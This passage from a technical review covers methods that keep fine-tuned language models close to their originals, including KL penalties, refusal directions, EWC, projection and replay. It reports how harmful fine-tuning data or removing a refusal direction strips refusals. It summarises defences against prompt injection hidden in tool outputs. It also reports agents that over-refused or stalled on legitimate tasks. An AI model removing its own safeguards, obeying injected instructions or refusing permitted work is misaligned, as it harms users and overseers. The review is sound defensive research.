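| 100 times | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.0002 |

The multiplier is never negative, so this loss slows the model down but doesn't pull it back, as a KL penalty would. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. They also tried the same value everywhere. The original Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 25.5% on the mathematics test in the last column:

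| β | Attack success after 100 harmful examples | Attack success after summarisation | Accuracy after mathematics training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 88.9% | 23.4% | 41.7% |
| 0.1 on all tokens | 86.2% | 3.9% | 39.4% |
| 0.5 on all tokens | 7.2% | 3.5% | 34.8% |
| 2.0 on all tokens | 0.5% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Strong on the first five tokens only | 4.6% | 3.2% | 37.4% |

The weak constraint failed against harmful data. The strong one protected refusals but ruined the model's performance on mathematics, though the model could still learn much of the summarisation and database tasks. Applying the constraint mainly to the opening tokens gave most of the protection with much less loss of performance.

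The table is misleading for harmless data, where even the weak constraint appears to work, because all the constrained runs also used learning-rate warm-up. Warm-up makes the first ten updates smaller than the rest. Ordinary SFT with the same warm-up reduced attack success after fine-tuning on summarisation to 3.8%, compared with 23.1% for the constraint without warm-up. On the database task, either measure was enough by itself. Warm-up is therefore a sensible first step for a developer with clean data, since it adds no overhead. Against harmful examples, warm-up alone had no effect, and the constraint provided most of the protection.

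Qi and colleagues also tried to make refusals depend less on their first few tokens before any task training. They trained the chat model on 256 harmful requests, often paired with answers that started with up to 100 tokens of a harmful reply and then switched to a refusal. They mixed in the original model's own answers to everyday prompts. Attacks that started the model's reply with five harmful tokens then succeeded only 2.8% of the time. After later training on summarisation, the attack success rate was 2.1%, but training on 100 harmful examples still raised it to 55.2%.

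### Selected words in the vocabulary

*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces PACT, a method that selects tokens by identity, wherever they appear in the answer. To find these tokens, the researchers gave harmful prompts to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recorded which tokens had a higher average probability across its full replies than in the base model, and kept the top 50. The first ten include "I", "cannot", "Such", "provide" and a comma. Raising the scores of these 50 tokens in Qwen2.5-7B cut attack success from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising the scores of 50 random tokens had no such effect. Blocking the 50 selected tokens raised attack success only to 41.5%, so the model could often avoid a harmful answer without them.

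During fine-tuning, PACT adds a forward KL penalty over these 50 tokens at every position of the training answers. To set the penalty's target, it multiplies the reference model's probability for each token by a weight and rescales the results to sum to 1. The weight is larger for tokens that set the safe model further apart from the base model. Because this target already differs from the reference model, the penalty is nonzero at the start of training, whereas an ordinary KL penalty starts at zero. If the software also rescales the fine-tuned model's probabilities over the 50 tokens, as the description suggests, the penalty does not depend on their total. For example, with equal weights, a drop in the probabilities for "I" and "Such" from 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.006 and 0.002 would add no penalty, because their ratio stays the same.

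PACT has another component for harmful training examples. When the reference model reads a harmful answer up to some point, it too becomes more likely to continue it, which makes it a poor guide. PACT therefore blends in the scores that the reference model gives when it reads the answer so far without the user's request. An experiment that added the components one at a time shows how much this matters. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to classify news, with 10% harmful examples in the data:

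| Penalty | Attack success, HarmBench | Attack success, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|
| KL over the whole vocabulary | 73.0% | 36.7% |
| KL over the 50 tokens | 69.0% | 25.9% |
| With a weight for each token | 51.5% | 18.9% |
| With the reference model's scores without the request | 10.5% | 6.7% |
| With those scores fading at later positions | 13.5% | 5.8% |

Restricting the penalty to 50 tokens, the idea in the paper's title, accounts for only 4 of the 60 points gained on HarmBench. Most of the gain comes from correcting the reference model's scores.

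PACT helped mainly when the fine-tuning data contained harmful examples. With no harmful examples in the news data, plain SFT left HarmBench attack success at 8.0%, close to the original 7.0%. PACT reduced it to 6.0% but also lowered accuracy from 90.9% to 88.6%. When 5% of the examples were harmful, attack success rose to 93.0% with SFT but only to 9.0% with PACT. PACT is therefore mainly useful to companies that let customers fine-tune on their own data. Developers who trust their data have less need for it, because clean data caused little drift in this experiment.

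Wang and colleagues also reran the objective from Qi and colleagues, and the results depended heavily on the model. After training on mathematics with 10% harmful examples, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 56.0% with this objective, no better than before training, and 81.7% with plain SFT. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned the task well but answered 78.5% of the HarmBench requests. The settings that worked for Llama-2 evidently need retuning for other models.

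### A refusal direction

Refusal also corresponds to a direction in a model's activations. This refusal direction is the average activation over harmful requests minus the average over harmless ones, measured at a given layer. Increasing the activations along this direction makes a model refuse more, and removing their component along it makes the model comply.

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, recalculated this direction as they fine-tuned three models on 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 everyday instructions. It turned steadily away from the original, most of all in the first pass over the data, and the deeper layers consistently changed a great deal. Their method, ProCon, tries to hold it in place. For each token of a training answer and each layer, the software computes the projection r·x, where r is the original refusal direction at unit length and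 x is the activation. Before training it records the value for the original model. During training the loss adds

α × |current projection − original projection|,

summed over tokens and layers. An activation has thousands of coordinates and the penalty fixes its position along only one line, so the model can still change in all other directions.

A constant α of 0.1 or 0.2 reduced the damage. Values of 1 or 2 protected refusals better but interfered with learning, so Du and colleagues applied them only early in training and then removed the penalty. They also tried adding 1,000 safety examples, because harmless training prompts all lie on one side of the refusal direction. The figures are average attack success on six tests, four of which disguise the request to get past the model's safeguards:

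| | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.1% | 5.7% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2% | 71.3% | 69.1% |
| Moderate penalty throughout | 28.8% | 62.7% | 36.3% |
| Strong penalty early on | 20.5% | 37.9% | 33.5% |
| Strong penalty early on, with safety examples | 12.9% | 9.2% | 17.6% |

Accuracy on the reasoning task stayed within a point of ordinary fine-tuning in every case. However, the strong early penalty requires longer training, because the model learns little of the task while the penalty applies. The best length varies between models.

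ProCon's contribution to the last row is clear only for Llama-2, because the paper doesn't report results for the safety examples alone on the other two models. On Llama-2, those examples alone brought attack success down to 35.3%. The attack figures also come from phrase matching, which has the weaknesses described earlier. GPT-4o's harmfulness scores support the broad pattern, but on Llama-2 they show no further benefit from adding the safety examples.

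### The last layer on a few harmful prompts

*Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) constrains activations only at the last layer, at the end of the prompt. Before fine-tuning, the method runs the original model on a few harmful requests and stores the final activation for each. During fine-tuning, it adds a penalty to the loss, equal to λ times the average squared distance between the current and stored activations. The penalty does not apply to the task data.

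The last layer matters because its activation, h, directly determines the score of each possible next token. That score is h·w, where w is a fixed vector for the token, so two models with the same h and the same token vectors give exactly the same next-token probabilities. Constraining an earlier layer doesn't guarantee this, because later layers can undo whatever the constraint preserved. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B with 10% harmful data, constraining layer 2 left 76.8% of replies to harmful requests harmful, compared with 55.9% for layer 30 and 5.8% for layer 32, the last. This fits the finding of Guo and colleagues that copying the final layer's state from the original model restored nearly all of the preference for refusal tokens.

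Averaged over four tasks, the penalty with eight harmful prompts reduced harmful replies from 70.7% to 5.7%. Task performance was 78.2%, compared with 78.1% for ordinary SFT, and training took 7% longer. With a single randomly chosen prompt, the penalty reduced harmful replies from 67.8% to about 6%. Lu and colleagues attribute this to harmful requests lying close together in the final layer. Their average squared distance from the chosen prompt was about 2.5, compared with 6.8 for harmless requests.

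Matching h at the end of a prompt amounts to matching the probabilities of the reply's first token. An ordinary KL penalty on the same eight prompts would also do this, but the experiments did not include one as a baseline. The low overhead and strong results may therefore come mostly from the choice of harmful anchor prompts rather than from the use of activations. The tests covered sentiment, news topics, arithmetic and general instructions, but not harmless requests that sound harmful. The final-layer activations for such requests are probably close to those for the harmful prompts, so developers who use this method should check for excessive refusal.

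### Fisher information

A constraint on weights needs some measure of how much each weight matters. Fisher information provides one, and it follows from KL divergence by a short derivation. Let Δθ be the change in the weights, and let g and H be the first and second derivatives of ln R(y) with respect to the weights, at the original model. For a small change,

ln T(y) ≈ ln R(y) + gᵀΔθ + ½ ΔθᵀHΔθ.

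Forward KL is the average of ln R(y) − ln T(y) over answers from the reference model. Writing E for that average,

KL ≈ −E[g]ᵀΔθ − ½ Δθᵀ E[H] Δθ.

Probabilities sum to 1 whatever the weights are, so the sum of R(y)g over all answers is zero, and the first term vanishes. Differentiating that sum once more gives E[H] = −E[ggᵀ]. Therefore

KL ≈ ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ, where F = E[ggᵀ]

is the Fisher information matrix. Reverse KL has the same approximation.

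A model with a single weight, the log-odds of refusing a request, and a refusal probability of 0.9 has F = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If the probability falls to 0.85, the formula gives 0.010 nats and the true forward KL is 0.011. If it falls to 0.5, the formula gives 0.22 nats and the true value is 0.37. The approximation is good for small changes and underestimates this larger one.

F depends on the prompts used to calculate it, just as KL does. Springer and colleagues define a separate matrix for each behaviour, so a matrix for refusals has to be calculated from requests the model should refuse. A weight that matters only for refusals will look unimportant in a matrix calculated from arithmetic prompts. The derivation also requires answers sampled from the model itself. Some definitions, such as the one in *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026), instead average over the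 answers in a dataset, which can give a different F when the model would rarely give those answers.

### Elastic weight consolidation

For a model with 8 billion weights, F has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) keeps only the diagonal, one number Fᵢ per weight, which is the average squared gradient for that weight. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) writes the full loss as

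new task loss + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ\*)²,

where θᵢ\* is the weight's value after the earlier training. At λ = 1 the penalty is the KL approximation above without its off-diagonal terms. For a small image classifier, 200 examples were enough to estimate the Fᵢ.

*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), which introduced the method, derived the same penalty from Bayes' rule. The first task's training data make some weight values more probable than others. The paper approximates this probability distribution by a bell curve centred on the trained weights, narrow for weights with large Fᵢ and wide for the rest, and uses it as the prior for the second task.

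The simpler alternative is to penalise the squared distance from the starting weights, which treats every Fᵢ as equal. If one weight has an Fᵢ of 100 and another 0.01, moving either by 0.1 adds the same distance, but the approximation gives 0.5 nats for the first move and 0.00005 for the second. A distance penalty can therefore permit serious damage and block harmless learning. Lu and colleagues demonstrated the damage by training a model on harmful examples under a strict distance penalty. Between steps 60 and 600, its distance from the original hardly changed, from 0.90 to 0.88, while its harmful score rose from 8 to 73. Ordinary harmless training moved the weights by more than 2. They present this as evidence against EWC too, although their experiment limited plain distance and did not weight the parameters by importance.

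EWC's diagonal formula ignores interactions between weights. If two weights have an Fᵢ of 1 each and an off-diagonal Fisher entry of −0.99, raising both by 0.1 produces a KL divergence of about 0.0001 nats, but the formula predicts 0.01. Raising one and lowering the other by the same amount produces about 0.02 nats, twice the prediction. The underestimate can be far greater when a behaviour depends on many weights moving together. EWC also measures importance only once, at the start, whereas a KL penalty compares the models' outputs at every step. However, EWC doesn't need a reference model during training, only two stored numbers per weight.

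### What low rank limits

LoRA limits the rank of a weight update but does not by itself limit drift, as some developers assume. With rank r, the added term BAx depends on the input x only through the r numbers in Ax, and the change to the layer's output is a combination of at most r directions. LoRA does not limit the size of that change, and in ordinary LoRA, training determines the directions.

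A rank-1 weight change can be enough to remove refusals. If the unit vector r is a layer's refusal direction, subtracting the rank-1 matrix r(rᵀW) from the weight matrix W removes that direction from the layer's output entirely. Lu and colleagues restricted the change further, using rank-1 LoRA with A frozen at a random vector and training only B on harmful data. The model learned to give harmful answers in every trial. Random vectors in such large spaces are nearly perpendicular to one another, so there must be a great many separate ways to remove refusals, and blocking a few leaves the others open.

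LoRA often makes a model less harmful than training all the weights does, but not reliably. Springer and colleagues compared the two methods, scoring harmfulness from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). They chose 100 everyday instructions whose gradients resembled those of harmful examples. Training on these instructions raised Llama-3.2-3B's score from 1.11 to 1.18 with LoRA and to 3.70 with all weights. It raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 1.24 to 3.15 with LoRA and to 3.68 with all weights. After training on risky financial advice, Llama was more harmful with LoRA (4.71) than with all weights trained (3.82).

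### Projection onto a safety subspace

Companies often release both a base model and a version with instruction and safety training. The difference between their weights shows what that training changed, and several methods use it to infer which parts of the weights matter for safety.

*Safe LoRA* (2024) corrects a finished adapter. For each layer, it builds a projection matrix from the difference between the aligned and base weights and applies it to the LoRA update. It replaces the original update with the projected one only in layers where the two differ too much in direction. The method needs no data or further training, but it requires the base model's weights and a threshold for the difference in direction.

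Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, apply the idea during training. They split each update ΔW into a part along the alignment direction d and a part perpendicular to it, and penalise the second:

task loss + λ × ‖perpendicular part of ΔW‖².

Moving Llama-2-7B's weights a long way along d left the model safe, but moving them in a harmful direction quickly made it unsafe. The paper calls the region of safe weights a "narrow safety basin". With 10% harmful data, the penalty reduced harmful outputs from 17.6% to 4.0% at the same accuracy. With clean data, it reduced them from 2.4% to 1.6%.

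The paper's argument for the perpendicular penalty is weaker than these results. It reports that harmful updates had an average cosine similarity of 0.0006 with d, compared with 0.0085 for random directions, and concludes that harm lies in the space perpendicular to d. But both figures are close to zero because almost any two directions in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. A random update is already more than 99.99% perpendicular to d, so if d is a single direction, the penalty is almost the same as a penalty on plain distance. If d is a whole weight matrix, as the paper's formula seems to intend, and that matrix is square and full rank, the perpendicular part would be exactly zero and the penalty would have no effect. The software presumably uses something between a single direction and a full-rank matrix.

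AsFT also did not transfer well. When Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with 10% harmful examples, HarmBench attacks succeeded 95% of the time after AsFT, compared with 87% after plain SFT.

### Averaging and adding weights

A developer can also leave training alone and adjust the result. WiSE-FT, a method first developed for image models, averages the original and fine-tuned weights:

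θ = θ₀ + α(θ\_tuned − θ₀), with α between 0 and 1.

The Fisher approximation suggests why this can work well. Drift grows with the square of the change, so moving a fraction α of the way produces α² of the drift. If the fine-tuned weights are at a minimum of the task loss and that loss is also roughly quadratic, the same move gives 1 − (1 − α)² of the improvement:

| α | Share of the drift | Share of the task improvement |
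|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 75% |
| 0.75 | 56% | 94% |

Going halfway would keep three-quarters of the improvement and a quarter of the drift. Real models can differ a lot from this estimate, since both approximations fail for large changes and a refusal rate can drop abruptly. But testing several values of α requires no retraining.

Task arithmetic treats the difference between two sets of weights as a vector that developers can scale, add or subtract. To restore refusals, they might subtract an unsafe model's weights from a safe one's and add some multiple of the result, v, to the fine-tuned model. By the Fisher approximation, this changes the KL from the original model by

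ΔθᵀFv + ½ vᵀFv.

The second term is never negative, so adding v brings the model closer to the original only if v opposes the fine-tuning change strongly enough in the directions that matter. Otherwise, adding v increases drift, even if the model refuses more. In tests by Du and colleagues, one such method lowered attack success in Llama-2 by about 12 points and slightly reduced accuracy.

*SafeMERGE* (2025) combines merging with the test from Safe LoRA. It merges a layer with the corresponding layer of a safety-tuned model only if the layer's update points away from the safety subspace. For Qwen-2, the researchers built the subspace once from the base model and once from a model tuned on 500 safety examples. Most of the layers' projections were the same in both cases, so the exact choice of safety data may not matter much.

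### Does safety occupy its own subspace?

Projection methods assume that some set of weight directions affects safety and little else. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues tested this assumption in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), using five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They took the difference between the aligned and base weights, found the directions in which it was largest, and projected later updates onto them, including one from training on mathematics and another from training on harmful answers.

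The harmful update and the mathematics update had about the same share of their size in these directions. Keeping only that part of each update preserved more of the mathematics gain, and more of the harm, than a random projection of the same size did. Any change in these directions seems to have a large effect on the model, so they are probably not specific to safety.

The researchers then trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful data and removed the part of the update that lay in the supposed safety subspace. This reduced both harmfulness and accuracy. It lowered accuracy more than removing random directions did, and reduced harm at a similar rate. They also found that, in the aligned models, the mathematics and harmful updates overlapped more with each other than either did with the alignment update. In models with separate safety tuning, the safety update overlapped more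 with the mathematics update than with the harmful one. These results are strong evidence against methods that build their subspace from the difference between aligned and base weights, as Safe LoRA and AsFT do.

The paper's argument about activations is weaker. Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful and mathematical prompts produce activations that vary along much the same directions, and concluded that safety is not linearly separable there either. But two groups can vary along the same directions and still be easy to tell apart. For example, if one group has points at (1, x) and another has points at (−1, x), for many values of x, both groups span the whole plane, yet the sign of the first coordinate separates them. A refusal direction is similar, because it is the difference between two groups' average activations. Ponkshe and colleagues also recorded activations at the last generated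 token, whereas Lu and colleagues and Du and colleagues looked at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to start its answer. The results on activations are therefore compatible.

Springer and colleagues also criticise projection, but for a different reason. They calculated compressed Fisher matrices from 100 safe replies and found a few large values followed by a steep drop, which suggests that safe behaviour is sensitive to a few directions. They object to projection because of the curvature effect described earlier and because these directions change as the weights move, so directions identified only at the start gradually become outdated.

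That objection is strongest against developers who only check that the first gradients avoid the sensitive directions. If the software projects out movement along those directions at every step, curvature cannot push the weights into them, and by the Fisher approximation drift stays small as long as the directions do not change. The paper argues that they rotate, but it does not train a model with a projection to measure how much this matters. Its overlap score, which estimates damage as ΔθᵀFΔθ, distinguished most of the dangerous datasets from safe ones when all the weights were trainable, but not with LoRA, the setting where developers most often use projection.

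One critique finds no safety subspace and the other finds a small one. Both could be right if the directions that matter most for safety also matter for many other tasks. Springer and colleagues calculated their matrices only from safe replies, so their results do not show whether mathematics or ordinary conversation would give the same directions.

Some evidence suggests that safety can be separated from other abilities. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that when LoRA teaches a model to refuse, the update is largely perpendicular to the directions the model already uses, and the model keeps its general abilities. This shows that a developer can add safety without disturbing other skills, but not that later training on other skills will preserve safety. The paper also reports that training all the weights produced overlapping subspaces, so the result may not hold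 for a model whose original safety training changed all its weights.

Projection also makes the update smaller, and a smaller update usually causes less drift whatever its direction, so the reported successes of projection methods do not show that the choice of subspace matters. A fair test would compare each projected model with an interpolation between the original and fine-tuned weights, with the mixing coefficient α chosen so that both models have the same accuracy on the new task. If the projected model refused no more harmful requests than the interpolated one, the supposed safety subspace would have contributed nothing.

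## Replaying earlier data and the model's own answers

Replay means mixing examples of a model's earlier behaviour into the new training data. The combined loss is

new-task loss + λ × replay loss,

where λ sets how heavily the old examples count. Many developers simply add old examples to the training set in some proportion, such as one for every ten new ones, which has much the same effect.

In an early case of replay, OpenAI mixed pretraining text into InstructGPT's reinforcement learning (2022). With a suitable weight, this reversed the declines on two reading-comprehension tests and reduced reward only slightly. Raising the KL coefficient instead reduced reward much more and never fully restored either score. The KL penalty may have helped less because it applied to answers to customers' prompts, few of which resembled the reading tests.

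### Fixed answers or full probabilities

A developer can replay old prompts with fixed answers, using the ordinary SFT loss, or use a forward KL penalty to match the reference model's full probabilities on those prompts. Suppose the reference model refuses a request with probability 0.9. Replaying one stored refusal many times pushes that probability towards 1, while the KL penalty holds it at 0.9.

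The two losses agree on average if the reference model wrote the answers, as Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, point out. With T and R as before, the average SFT loss is

−Σ R(y) ln T(y) = KL(R ‖ T) − Σ R(y) ln R(y).

The last term does not depend on the fine-tuned model, so both losses have the same average gradient, but the SFT gradient varies more from sample to sample. When both models refuse with probability 0.9, the KL gradient on the refusal's score is zero. The SFT gradient is −0.1 if the sampled answer is a refusal and 0.9 if it is compliance. These gradients average to zero across samples, but each sample still moves the weights.

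Marek and colleagues pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on educational web pages and fine-tuned it on mathematical text. Matching the original model's full probabilities on old text caused the least forgetting, whether that text was real or generated by the model. Replaying fixed text did slightly worse, and LoRA without replay learned less and forgot more. In smaller models, replay also made high learning rates usable, so training reached the same loss on the new data sooner and with little forgetting. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) finds that replaying old data can also help models learn a new subject from fewer examples.

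### When the original data is unavailable

Most companies that release a model's weights do not release its training data. Nemotron 3 Super is an exception, and the *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning the model on a mixture of new data, some of its published post-training data and answers generated by the unmodified model. Developers without access to the original data have to use similar public text or generate replacement examples with the unmodified model.

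Marek and colleagues tried two sources of replay text while teaching Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. The first was text the model wrote when given only the marker that starts a document. This text resembled its pretraining data, such as medical abstracts and program code. The second was a public substitute, the pretraining data of another model, OLMo 3. A KL penalty on either source almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. Training on the OLMo 3 data with the ordinary loss caused more forgetting than using no replay, perhaps because the model was learning a new collection of text instead of preserving its old predictions.

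Riemer and colleagues had more success with substitute text. Their method, approximate regularised replay, adds passages from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and trains on them with the ordinary next-token loss. It combines this with the KL penalty described earlier. They used the same five writing tasks, four Qwen2.5 models and LoRA adapters as in their tests of the penalty alone:

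| Web passages per new example | β | Forgetting | Learning | Computation, before the cost of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15.4 points | 2.5 points | 1× |
| 0 | 0.001 | 8.4 points | 2.7 points | 1× |
| 1 | 0 | 5.4 points | 2.4 points | 2× |
| 1 | 0.001 | 2.8 points | 2.6 points | 2× |
| 1 | 0.01 | −0.1 points | 1.5 points | 2× |
| 3 | 0 | 4.6 points | 2.5 points | 4× |
| 3 | 0.001 | 2.0 points | 2.7 points | 4× |
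| 7 | 0 | 4.9 points | 2.5 points | 8× |

(The paper prints 2.7 for learning with three passages and no penalty, but its figures for the four models average 2.5.)

Combining one passage per example with a weak penalty removed more than four-fifths of the forgetting without reducing learning. Using three passages doubled the computation again and reduced the loss by less than one more point. The largest model still lost 3.8 points with three passages and the weak penalty. None of the tests measured refusals, and ordinary web pages contain few examples of an assistant declining a request, so these results are not evidence that web text protects safeguards.

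The amount of training may explain why substitute text helped in one study and hurt in the other. Riemer and colleagues used 1,000 new examples per task and at most 7,000 web passages. Marek and colleagues used around 200,000 Verilog examples, which gave the model far longer to pick up the habits of the substitute text. The studies also disagree about generated text, which Riemer and colleagues found had too little variety to make a meaningful difference. A developer who generates old examples should check how varied they are before relying on them.

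For a chat model, the developer can also collect a range of old prompts and have the reference model answer them. This gives more control over which behaviour the examples cover and is the easiest way to include refusals.

### Self-distillation

In self-distillation, the original model or a close copy supplies the training targets, sometimes including those for the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues' results suggest that such targets should cause less forgetting, and *MixSD* (2026) hypothesizes that learning unlikely tokens requires weight changes that disrupt other behaviour.

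The difficulty is that the original model may not know how to do the new task. One solution is to show it the correct answer. In the method that *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* proposes, called GCD, a teacher copy of the model sees the question and the correct answer, while the student sees only the question. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities at each token of the correct answer. An earlier method, SDFT, has the student write its own answer and uses the teacher's probabilities along that. Averaged over four Qwen and Llama models trained to use software tools, the results were:

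| | New task | Five general tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.6% | 64.0% |
| SFT | 63.1% | 60.4% |
| SDFT | 53.9% | 61.8% |
| GCD | 67.3% | 60.8% |

SDFT forgot the least but also learned the least. It retained the most with Llama-3.1-8B, whose general average stayed at 66.0% while its tool-use score fell from 52.6% to 35.1%. GCD learned more than SFT but retained only slightly more. The weights of GCD's teacher slowly follow the student's during training, so nothing keeps the student close to the original model.

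Self-distillation can better prevent forgetting. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), it reduced the drop in performance on held-out facts from about 10 points to about 3, while the model learned new facts just as quickly. Matching only the most likely tokens worked as well as matching the whole vocabulary, but matching randomly chosen tokens was no better than SFT.

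### RAISED

*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) uses self-distillation to defend AI agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent reads, such as a web page or email. The agent already behaves well without the hidden instructions, so its original behaviour can serve as the target. A frozen copy of the model writes and solves small tool-use tasks, then writes attacks to insert into the tools' outputs. A trainable copy reads each task with or without the attack and is trained to match the frozen copy's probabilities on the clean version.

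To compare training methods, the researchers trained Gemma-4-12B on the same 5,000 task records with SFT, DPO and self-distillation, using the same LoRA settings and number of steps. They then measured KL from the original model on 500 ordinary questions that involved neither tools nor attacks. The figures are nats per token:

| Method | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Forward KL, longer training | Reverse KL, longer training |
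|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.044 | 0.055 | 0.061 | 0.077 |
| DPO | 0.029 | 0.030 | 0.037 | 0.040 |
| Self-distillation | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0016 | 0.0017 |

Over a 100-token answer, the first column comes to 4.4 nats for SFT and 0.1 for self-distillation. DPO drifted even though its preferred and rejected answers both came from the original model, so preventing drift also required a loss that held the probabilities in place. Both directions of KL use the original model's answers, so the reverse figures could miss new behaviour that appears only when the tuned model writes its own answers. The researchers removed questions likely to provoke a refusal, so the comparison does not show how well each method preserves refusals.

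The drift had practical effects. Some agents trained with the other methods stopped partway through legitimate tasks. Asked to change a password, one requested the verification code from the user although it could have read the code in the inbox. The researchers measured this cost on two sets of agent tasks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, using either a public dataset of tool calls (Glaive) or tasks the model had written:

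| Training data | Method | AgentDojo: tasks completed / attack success | AgentDyn: tasks completed / attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original model | 84.5% / 39.5% | 61.7% / 53.4% |
| Glaive | SFT | 73.2% / 0.5% | 17.5% / 1.5% |
| Glaive | DPO | 79.1% / 1.8% | 48.6% / 2.3% |
| Glaive | Self-distillation | 80.1% / 1.1% | 55.5% / 2.1% |
| Model's own tasks | DPO | 82.2% / 1.0% | 55.6% / 1.6% |
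| Model's own tasks | Self-distillation | 83.5% / 1.0% | 60.0% / 1.6% |

Changing the data helped about as much as changing from DPO to self-distillation. Most of the benefit came from asking the model for tasks that required it to act on legitimate instructions from a tool. Without that request, completion rates on tasks without attacks fell to 80.8% and 56.7%, close to the results with Glaive.

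Storing the frozen model's 256 most likely tokens at each position took about 15 gigabytes for 10,000 task records. The method treats the original model's behaviour as correct, so it also preserves that model's mistakes, as Dhouib and colleagues acknowledge.

### Choosing new examples for low drift

A developer with more new data than needed can also select the examples that are expected to disturb old behaviour least. *SAFE-DRIFT* predicts this disturbance from Fisher information, which approximates KL for small weight changes. The developer supplies a large pool of training examples, a few examples of the target task, and reference prompts on which the model's behaviour should not change.

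The software estimates the Fisher matrix F from the original model's answers to the reference prompts, and computes the gradient g of the loss on the target examples. It then looks for the weight change Δθ that most improves the target task while keeping the predicted drift, ½ΔθᵀFΔθ, within a budget ρ and also limiting the size of the change. When both limits apply, the best change is proportional to

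−(F + αI)⁻¹g,

where I is the identity matrix and α depends on the limits. Finally, the software picks a set of examples whose combined gradients come close to producing this change.

Suppose two directions help the target task equally, but moving along one causes 25 times as much drift. With drift values of 25 and 1 and α = 1, the formula gives a step that goes 13 times as far along the direction with less drift as along the other. This step produces 76% of the improvement and 9% of the drift of an equally long step that uses both directions evenly.

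Across SAFE-DRIFT runs with different settings, the rank correlation between predicted drift and measured KL was 0.967 for medical questions and 0.670 for emotional-support conversations. The prediction was less reliable for comparing selection methods. When OLMo-2-7B was fine-tuned to write code, SAFE-DRIFT had about one-twentieth the predicted drift of LESS, which selects examples by how closely their gradients match the target task. But SAFE-DRIFT's measured KL was higher, at 0.0127 nats versus 0.0098 for LESS. Random selection also had a lower KL than SAFE-DRIFT, at 0.0106, with similar coding results. Across five models, SAFE-DRIFT had the lowest measured KL in only two, one of them a tie.

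The paper also reports that SAFE-DRIFT beat replay on the coding task, but this was a poor test of replay. The old examples were sentences the model had not written, taken from StereoSet, a test of stereotypes. Adding them raised the measured KL of all three selection methods used with replay, and increasing their share from 10% to 20% raised it further. Training on them probably taught the model new text, as with the substitute text in the Verilog experiment. The experiments did not include replay of the model's own answers.

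A KL penalty on reference data was more effective on medical questions. Prismatic here is a method that selects varied examples:

| Method | Medical questions | Old behaviour | Measured KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-DRIFT | +3.4 points | −3.5 points | 4.00 nats |
| LESS with KL penalty | +2.1 points | +0.7 points | 1.97 nats |
| Prismatic with KL penalty | +3.0 points | +0.9 points | 1.53 nats |

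On emotional-support conversations, SAFE-DRIFT had the highest KL of the four methods compared, although its scores on old tasks improved most. Data selection might work better alongside a penalty than in place of one.

### How replay fails

Replay protects only behaviour that the old examples represent. For example, replaying only grammar questions and recipes may preserve a model's tone while its refusals disappear. SAFE-DRIFT has the same weakness, because its predicted drift is too low when the reference prompts omit an important behaviour.

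Adding refusals can also make a model refuse harmless prompts, especially if the developer copies the refusals from another model. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on safety examples containing stock refusals, explanations of why a request was harmful, or both. With 256 stock refusals, the model answered 48% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, and with 2,048 it answered only 16%. With explanations alone, it answered 71 to 75% after training on 256 to 1,024 examples, and it complied with at most 6% of harmful requests. With both explanations and stock refusals, it answered only 36 to 39% of the harmless prompts.

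Those experiments trained models to refuse and did not test whether replay preserves refusal, but they suggest that a model can learn to repeat a phrase from refusals it did not write. It is safer to replay the reference model's own refusals, together with its helpful answers to harmless requests that sound dangerous. The developer still has to test the result, because training on safety examples has made attacks succeed more often against some small models.

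A model may also lack room for both old and new knowledge. Marek and colleagues trained a 6-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, far more than usual for its size, and then taught it Spanish. Even with replay, it could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model of the same size with much less pretraining could learn Spanish without this loss. Most of their models were tiny, so it is unclear how soon larger ones reach this limit.

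Finally, a developer may not be allowed to keep the old data. Customer conversations and patient records can be subject to deletion rules, and a licence that covered the original training may not cover later use. Having the reference model generate examples avoids storing the originals, but models sometimes reproduce memorised passages, so the developer still needs to check the generated text for personal information.

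## Choosing a method and setting its strength

The choice of method depends first on access. A developer who controls training can use any of the constraints described so far. Someone who has only a finished model has to repair it, and a customer of a provider's fine-tuning service can usually change little except the data.

### What each kind of access allows

For a developer who controls training, the first measures to try are those that take the least work: a lower learning rate, warm-up and fewer passes over the data. If the model still drifts too much, the developer can add replay or a KL penalty on anchor prompts that represent the behaviour to keep.

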